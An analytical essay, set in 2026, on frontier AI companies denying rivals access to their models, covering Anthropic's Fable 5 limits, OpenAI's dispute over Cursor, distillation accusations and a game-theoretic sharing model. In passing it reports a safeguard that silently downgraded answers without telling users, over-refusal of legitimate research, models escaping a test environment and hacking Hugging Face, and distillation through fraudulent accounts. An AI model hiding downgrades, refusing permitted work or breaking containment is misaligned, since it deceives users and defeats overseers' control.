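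Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was still letting its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. In his view this was the worst of both options, because the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work by August, which supports the first half of Howard's argument. The second half depends on how much rivals lost. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, but she didn't name the tests. If that lead carried over to AI research, rivals had no equally good model to switch to at the time.

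Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on medical research. He joked that Claude would now refuse to help with cancer research and become "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. He may have overstated the effect, because Anthropic had aimed the hidden limit at frontier model development and said it would not affect the vast majority of coding work. But classifiers make mistakes, and Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and praised the model, said its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy" at launch.

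### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic backed down the day after the release, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the company's statement explaining the new system. Requests flagged by the safeguard would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and users would see this every time. Software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

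Anthropic conceded on disclosure but kept the restriction. An engineer at a rival company who asks Fable 5 for help with a pretraining pipeline can still get an answer from an older model. According to Penn, that model is 10 to 20 points weaker, which removes much of the reason to choose Fable 5 for the work. The engineer at least knows about the switch and can take the question elsewhere. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal altogether.

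Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake).

Anthropic warned that users might now see more of these mistakes while it improved the classifiers, so the change may have broadened the restriction in practice, at least for a while. The 0.03% estimate applies only to the hidden version. Anthropic's June statement covered only Fable 5, and the limits in its newer models may differ.

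Soon afterwards, Fable 5 went offline for an unrelated reason. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company restored global access two weeks later, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

Like Windsurf, Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several developers. It had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion in June 2026. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February and was already training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August, so one of OpenAI's customers now belonged to a competing developer.

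Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, but it would not supply Cursor with future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI described as similar to xAI's own. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that the violation was distillation. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it a greater responsibility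 to make sure customers used them within its terms.

OpenAI had a stronger case than Anthropic had made against Windsurf. Kaplan had objected to who the new owner would be, whereas OpenAI could point to a breach that the new owner's chief executive had admitted in court. But the two companies were also in a bitter personal and legal feud. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost in May because a jury found he had sued too late.

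Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said he was sorry about the decision and was talking to OpenAI. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), he wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

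Cursor's users would still have had some access to OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that they could use their own OpenAI keys for chat and agent tasks, though not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's coding extension in the editor. As with Windsurf, the company between the model developer and the users would have lost the most.

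The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the editor Grok Build two days earlier. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. SpaceX ended up with more access than Cursor had before the dispute, though Cursor had to wait for Astra.

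OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company published the financial terms. OpenAI also has not explained how the protections work. They might, for example, stop SpaceX from storing answers it could use for training, which would address the objection OpenAI raised in August.

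There are also commercial explanations. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats these suggestions but stresses that they are unconfirmed. The end of Musk's lawsuit is a poor explanation, because the jury ruled three months before OpenAI tried to cancel the contract.

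### Buying openly from a rival

SpaceX now openly buys access to its competitors' models. It sells them in Grok Build alongside its own Grok models, and says it wants customers to be able to choose.

Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor. When OpenAI announced its cut-off in August, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would keep increasing the computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and that he was excited about what Cursor would do at SpaceX. By contrast, a year earlier Anthropic had stopped supplying Windsurf because another competitor might buy it.

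One likely reason is that Anthropic depends on SpaceX for chips. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that in 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, which would be $15 billion a year. Anthropic has not said that the lease influenced its decision about Cursor, and it may also see SpaceX as less of a threat than OpenAI.

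TechCrunch thought SpaceX might want OpenAI as a large data-centre customer too. If so, a trailing developer with spare chips can offer a leader computing capacity, which is more valuable than subscription fees, in return for access.

These deals put the leaders' models in a product that SpaceX sells to programmers. They do not necessarily allow SpaceX's own researchers to use Astra or Claude to build the next Grok, the use that would most help SpaceX catch up. OpenAI and SpaceX have not said publicly whether their agreement permits it.

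## The case for refusing rivals

Leading developers give four main reasons for refusing rivals. They need to earn back what their models cost, they don't want to speed up less careful competitors, they want to be far enough ahead to slow down safely, and they are short of chips. Company statements often mix these reasons, but each justifies withholding different things, and any one of them can be wrong without undermining the others.

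### Earning back the cost of a model

American developers spent heavily on frontier models, betting that customers would pay for access, as City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* explains. A competitor that trains on the leader's outputs avoids part of that cost and can sell a similar model for less. The leader then has to cut its prices or lose customers, and investors have less reason to fund the next model. In an article carried by The Indian Express, computer scientist Pedro Domingos described expensive American models that "take a detour to China, where they lose all their value".

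The size of this damage depends on how much sooner the rival catches up. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $150 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it. If that takes eight months, the developer earns $1.2 billion and makes a profit, but if access to the model lets the rival match it in five, the developer earns $750 million and makes a loss.

The case for refusing rivals is strongest when they want the model's weights or want to train on its outputs. It is weaker for ordinary use, such as fixing bugs, because the rival is then a paying customer and the leader could charge more instead of refusing.

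Investment has continued so far. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, three months after it publicly accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices. Investors may yet lose confidence, a worry Osmonbekov (2026) raised in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* before the company went public. Competition has also pushed some prices down, which hurts returns but benefits customers. In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it called nearly as intelligent as Fable 5 at half the price.

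Critics add that Anthropic is badly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to object on principle to others training on its work without permission, but it doesn't refute the argument about returns.

### Speeding up less careful developers

A leader may also refuse because it thinks the rival would handle a powerful model carelessly. Refusing makes people safer only if the leader is right, access would significantly improve what the rival can build, and the rival can't get similar help elsewhere. The last condition often fails near the frontier, where a company a few weeks behind already has a nearly equal model of its own.

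Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) applied this reasoning to Chinese developers. It argued that a model trained illicitly on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. If the developer publishes the weights, those capabilities spread beyond any government's control. Anthropic also feared that Chinese developers would pass them to military and surveillance agencies. The company limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI research for a similar reason.

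However, the leader decides who counts as careful, and the leaders' own record is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amodei has acknowledged similar, though less severe, incidents at Anthropic. The United States also had no detailed safety standards for its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, so a company that a leader excluded as careless had no neutral test it could pass to regain access.

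Past decisions about access are also better explained by who the competitor was and what it could offer in return than by its safety practices. Anthropic cut off Windsurf because OpenAI might buy it, but that same summer trusted OpenAI to test Claude with some safeguards switched off. A year later, Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought the company.

### Keeping enough of a lead to slow down

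The argument most particular to Anthropic is that a developer needs a lead in order to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack suggested that a more capable swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators working inside each frontier company, with access like that of an employee
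- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance

Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two making models safer before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies, and he backed limits on chip exports and action against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

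A developer's lead determines how long it can pause for safety work without being overtaken. If a developer is six months ahead and its rival's pace doesn't change, it can pause for almost six months. If access to the leader's model lets the rival make up four of those months, only two remain.

Anthropic has a similar condition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its development of more capable models to safeguards. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A rival that used Claude to catch up could therefore eliminate the lead that might allow Anthropic to pause. If every developer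 adopted the same rule, nobody in a close race would pause.

The leads in this race are also far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about four months in early 2026, and Google and OpenAI were closer to Anthropic than those models were on the Artificial Analysis index. Refusing access might help preserve an American lead over China, but it would hardly allow Anthropic to stop for a year while Google and OpenAI carried on. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies, is meant to address that problem.

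A harder objection is that a leader may deny rivals its best research tool and then use that tool to extend its lead, rather than use the lead to slow down. Anthropic has kept using its best models to develop their successors, and METR's autumn study found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. This objection was part of Jeremy Howard's complaint about the Fable 5 limits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors respond by racing on capabilities as well as on safety, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but thinks the effect is weaker.

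Slower public releases are not enough to answer the objection, since developers can still make progress internally. *America First*, a newsletter essay on the pacing debate, makes this point but also offers an argument against refusal, which it calls speculation. If foreign open-weight developers depend heavily on copying American models, they will slow down when the American companies do. The leader could then keep its lead through a slowdown without refusing all its rivals access.

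Anthropic has given up some of its lead by delaying Mythos and by waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. But the argument would be much stronger if a leader said how large a lead it needed and what work it would stop once it had it. Without such a commitment, a rival has little reason to accept being shut out for the sake of a future slowdown.

### Scarce computing power

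Serving a model takes chips, and a leader short of them has to choose which customers to serve. Jared Kaplan gave this as another reason for cutting off Windsurf in 2025. Selling capacity to a rival also leaves the leader with less for its own research, and Anthropic, in a paper on competition with China up to 2028, called computing power "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models".

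Let p be the price a customer pays for an hour of chip time, v the value of that hour in the leader's best alternative use, and d the harm the leader expects from helping this particular customer. Selling makes sense when

p > v + d.

A shortage raises v by the same amount whether the customer is a hospital or a competing developer. Only d is specific to the competitor, and lost returns, careless use or a smaller lead can make it high. A shortage by itself therefore justifies higher prices or usage limits for everyone.

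The Windsurf case fits this analysis, since Anthropic still had capacity to serve Windsurf's users when they bought access directly. A shortage can help a rival that has chips to rent out, as SpaceX does. The argument does not apply to sharing research methods or weights, which the rival would use on its own machines.

### Distillation without permission

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese developers of gaining access anyway and training their own models on the answers.

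In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs, according to Just Security. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba, which it linked to almost 25,000 more accounts, The Standard reported.

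A larger set of accusations came on 10 September in a threat report by Anthropic, which Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarised. It covered at least seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's main figures over the year were:

| Published | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
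|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
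| September | Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the first period to about 1.6 million in the second, although Anthropic may also have become better at finding the traffic. The counts measure the scale of the activity much better than its value, because one exchange can be a single line or a long piece of software.

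The developers seem to have wanted more than training data. Anthropic said Alibaba had also used Claude to build its internal training systems and to study model architecture. This kind of research help makes a leader's model valuable to a rival. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these claims. Anthropic said it was highly confident that it had correctly identified the three developers in its February report, and that other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the identifications. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert accusing six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. They named StepFun as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI later said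 it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). This explanation of K3's gains leaves open whether Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs.

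Chinese officials gave a fuller defence at talks in Chengdu in July, telling American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed the American view that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap.

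The disagreement is partly about law. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Anthropic objects that its models were distilled without permission, through false accounts and in breach of its regional ban. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of outputs begins, which suggests they find the boundary unclear. Unauthorised distillation also happens outside China. Musk, for example, admitted that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms.

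### How American companies and the government responded

In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about attempts to copy their models. Each company sees only the traffic to its own models, so shared information can reveal a campaign that looks minor to any one of them. The leading developers are therefore also cooperating to exclude other developers, while still competing with one another.

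The White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property in the same month. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, called large-scale covert distillation unacceptable, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer's office called Chinese distillation a form of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale cases that amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters may supply only with a licence.

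According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not put any of the model companies on that list over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Existing export controls did not cover distillation.

The main measure since then is a Commerce Department rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted places. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators already providing these services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will decide case by case.

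The rule does not change access to American models, but it could slow Chinese developers more than the anti-distillation measures do. Sources told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come a year or more apart, up from six months. One source also blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

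### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July, the dispute over Chinese copying divided American companies. Z.ai and Moonshot had just released strong open-weight models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering banning Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised concerns about these models with officials in Washington. On 22 July, nearly 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association urged the administration not to limit access to Chinese models.

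Two days later, 25 organisations led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories also included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories as of 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The later version of the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined.

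The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights lower costs and spread the gains from AI, and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They accepted that a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, recently used an open model from Z.ai to analyse the attack by OpenAI's models, after closed commercial models refused the work on security grounds.

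The signatories defended distillation as a technique while calling for targeted legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". OpenAI could therefore sign without giving up its complaint about Chinese developers. The signatories also did not ask OpenAI or Google to serve their best models to rivals. A trailing developer would keep the right to build on published weights but gain no new right to use a closed model.

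The companies' positions largely matched how they make money. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and Microsoft rents out the computers that run them. OpenAI's position was less consistent. Altman supported open source in public, while allies of the company quietly lobbied for restrictions, according to The Indian Express.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop a hostile government or a criminal. He instead supported tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

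He rejected the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. His counterexample was biology, where someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted each model tested before release to determine how dangerous it is.

Many critics doubted that safety was the whole motive. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. Investor Bill Gurley described one side of the dispute as "people who want OpenAI and Anthropic to own everything". In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) also rejected the idea that distillation is theft. He sees it as learning from another system's observable results, much as the leading models learned from other people's writing.

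A company can profit from a rule that is also justified, so the charge of self-interest has to be judged separately for each measure. Amodei's testing proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which partly addresses the worry about small competitors. A trailing developer near the frontier would still face the cost and delay of testing, but so would Anthropic. Action against distillation is easier to suspect of self-interest because it would protect Anthropic from competitors without slowing its own releases.

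## The case for sharing in return for restraint

If a leader refuses a rival access to its models, the rival can keep racing with whatever it has. The leader could instead offer a technology-sharing bargain, in which it shares some of its technology and the rival stops pursuing the most dangerous kind in return. The leader then has less reason to hurry, and the rival gets technology it would otherwise have to develop itself.

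Stafford and Trager (2022) used a mathematical model in *The IAEA Solution* to work out when such a bargain could hold. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building weapons. The paper is a draft from July 2022, marked preliminary on its first page, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal since. Neither its page at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Stafford worked, nor a list of Trager's publications from the Belgian institute CERIS mentions a journal.

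### How the race works

The model has two players, which Stafford and Trager treat as states. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Every period then follows the same steps:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A player that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It also has a probability ϕ of causing a failure, such as an accident, and every failure costs both players λ.
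3. A discovery that goes beyond what either player already knew has a probability θ of producing transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither player knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
4. If nobody has reached TAI, the player with more knowledge chooses how much to share, from nothing to everything the other lacks.

The first player to reach TAI gains τ in every later period, while the other loses κ. Discoveries are random, so the trailing player can overtake the leader even when both do research.

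In the game-theoretic model, knowledge received from the other player carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it and the laggard can avoid the leader's mistakes. This assumption is optimistic for AI. An AI model that one company runs safely under its own controls may cause an accident at another, and some leaders have had serious incidents with models they had tested.

### The bargain and the threat behind it

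Without a deal, both players do research until one reaches TAI or the laggard drops out after falling too far behind. Under the deal, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery, it shares one older unit with the laggard. Suppose the leader has 10 units and the laggard has 8. When the leader discovers its eleventh unit, it gives the laggard a ninth, so the gap is still 2. The leader does not share its last discovery, the one that produces TAI.

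The players enforce the deal with a threat called a grim trigger. If the leader ever fails to share a unit it owes, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and both return to the race they would have run without a deal.

The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI (TAI) first. The laggard gains knowledge as fast, on average, as it would have through its own research, without paying for that research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is trying out new technology.

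### What the leader gives up by sharing

A unit of knowledge produces a total benefit α in each period. If both players have it, they get α/2 each, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of α. With stocks of A₁ for the leader and A₂ for the laggard, the leader therefore receives

(α/2) × A₂ + α × (A₁ − A₂)

each period, before the cost of research. In one of the paper's examples α is 0.9, so a shared unit pays each player 0.45 and an exclusive unit pays its holder 0.9. The table compares the leader's payoff after keeping the bargain with its payoff after withholding the last unit it owed.

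| Leader's choice | Leader's stock | Laggard's stock | Leader's payoff per period | Laggard's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 11 | 9 | 9 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.85 | 9 × 0.45 = 4.05 |
| Withholds | 11 | 8 | 8 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.9 = 6.3 | 8 × 0.45 = 3.6 |

The leader is therefore tempted by an extra 0.45 a period. In a race, both players make discoveries at the same average rate, so the leader can expect to keep that extra unit of lead. The example values each period's payoff at 95% of the one before, so an extra 0.45 every period from the next one on is worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 today.

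In the race that follows, the laggard's research causes failures, which lower the leader's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period in this example. The leader may also lose the race for TAI. Its payoff is 1 a period if it wins and -4 if it loses, so each period after a defeat is 5 worse than it would have been after a victory. The leader keeps the bargain if these expected losses outweigh the temptation to break it. Whether they do depends on how likely the laggard is to overtake the leader.

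### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In this example the bargain works only when the gap is exactly 2. At a gap of 1 the laggard defects. The deal would save it 1.25 a period (the research cost of 1 plus the 0.25 it would lose on average through its own failures) but would require it to give up a good chance of winning a much larger prize. At a gap of 3 or more the leader defects, because the laggard is so unlikely to overtake it that keeping an extra unit is worth the risk. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

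One might expect a laggard that far behind to give up on its own. Whether it does depends on how much basic AI is worth. Take a laggard with no hope of reaching TAI first. Its research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery pays it α/2 a period from then on. One period's research is therefore worth

0.4 × (α/2) × 19 = 3.8α

today, against a cost of 1.25. When α is 0.9, research is worth 3.42, so the laggard keeps at it however far behind it falls. Below an α of about 0.33, a laggard far enough behind stops without any deal, and the leader can keep everything to itself. The paper calls this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If failures are costly enough, a leader may also share with a distant laggard that would otherwise continue, simply to prevent the accidents its research would cause.

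For AI, the case where α is valuable seems more realistic. Better models earn money long before anyone reaches TAI, so a developer has good reason to keep improving its models even if it expects to lose the race.

High stakes can help the players reach a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap between the players, but the leader would always refuse because it had less to fear from losing. If basic AI is too valuable, the players can't sustain a deal at any gap, because both gain too much from breaking it.

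The general conditions for the Goldilocks effect are frequent discoveries, a middling value for basic AI, a low chance that any one discovery produces TAI, and high stakes. Stafford and Trager found these conditions partly by computation, so they don't have a full proof. A gap of 2 doesn't correspond to any number of months or index points, so the model can't be used to tell whether Anthropic's lead over Google is the right size. Other parameter values allow deals at several different gaps.

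Real players would also have to agree on what counts as a unit of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### Cheating in secret

In the model so far, both players can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also tested two versions in which one player can't.

In one version, the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. Using its own discoveries openly would expose it, and so would a failure. For some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader expects this and never agrees to share. For others, the laggard does better by keeping its promise, for example when TAI is many periods away or failures are likely.

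In the other version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one unit at fixed intervals. An honest but unlucky leader can run out of things to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the deal always has some chance of collapsing. Even so, both players sometimes find the deal worth keeping.

Monitoring would still be necessary, but these results suggest that a bargain might survive small-scale cheating, and that large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and purchases that the other side could notice. That argument is weaker for an AI developer that already has thousands of chips and researchers, because it could move them from permitted to forbidden work without buying anything.

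### Why payment can fail where sharing works

A leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but a single large payment doesn't work unless a court or government enforces the contract, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Regular payments have a less obvious problem. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows. Suppose the laggard would give up on its own at a gap of 6. The leader could then stop paying without starting a race. The laggard knows this, so at a gap of 5 it goes back to research while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying at 4, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller gap. If both players think this far ahead, they never make the deal.

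Sharing avoids the problem because it keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant. The laggard stays close enough to threaten a race, so the leader always has the same reason to comply. In the model, sharing can succeed where payment fails if basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. Payment does better in other cases, including some where sharing is impossible, and regular payments can continue for a long time when discoveries are slow.

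Stafford and Trager mention access to models only in a footnote, as another form of compensation. A leader could let the laggard use its technology through an API without explaining how it works. They don't model this, but hosted access is much like regular payments, since the leader can end it at any time and the laggard may learn little about building a comparable model. A laggard that stopped its own research and relied on API access would therefore become easier for the leader to abandon each year. If the laggard used the model for research, it would keep some of the knowledge it gained, but under the bargain it would have to give up research.

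### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could grow rapidly. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban transferring weapons technology to countries that didn't have it.

Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Some had considerable bargaining power, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Article III bars inspections from hindering peaceful nuclear work, and Article IV commits members to exchange equipment, materials and information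 for peaceful uses.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The nuclear powers offered help because several countries could plausibly build weapons soon, and most countries without weapons accepted it because they weren't close enough to building a bomb to prefer one. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 have the ability to build them.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much of this the exchange explains. Dane Swango argued that the United States had no commitment to help countries that gave up weapons when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to persuading those countries to join, and they quote Swango's own account of allies and non-aligned states demanding something in return.

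A more serious criticism is that civilian nuclear assistance may spread nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown with Jeffrey Kaplow all found evidence that countries receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire a bomb. Countries that already wanted weapons may have been keener to seek help, which would explain part of the pattern. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, acknowledges a "robust debate" over whether the existing regime has done more harm than good.

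Some evidence also supports the treaty. Fuhrmann found that countries that joined it were less likely to start a weapons programme. According to Rebecca Davis Gibbons, most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and this persuaded some countries to join. Help that depends on restraint may therefore have different effects from help without conditions. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), also describes the regime as a bargain that members keep only conditionally.

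The comparison with AI is weakest on what the laggard gives up. A country can run a nuclear power station without building a bomb, and inspectors can look for signs that it is building one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies work by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't widely used in the rest of society. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and their inspections expose more secrets when the technology is widespread. AI meets both conditions poorly. A training run for a better coding assistant may also be a step towards TAI, and inspecting it could reveal much of what a company sells.

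Security guarantees also helped, because an ally's nuclear protection made it safer for countries to give up their own weapons. A trailing AI company has no similar protector.

The superpowers also shared some technology purely for safety. The United States developed locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and shared them with the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing this kind of safety knowledge would signal cooperative intentions. An AI leader would risk less by sharing methods for monitoring models than by sharing methods for making them more capable. But safety methods alone are a poor reward for leaving the race, because a trailing developer can use them and keep racing.

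### From states to companies

Stafford and Trager treat private research as part of a state's effort when the state can control who gets the technology. A deal between two companies would differ from one between states, mostly in ways that make it harder.

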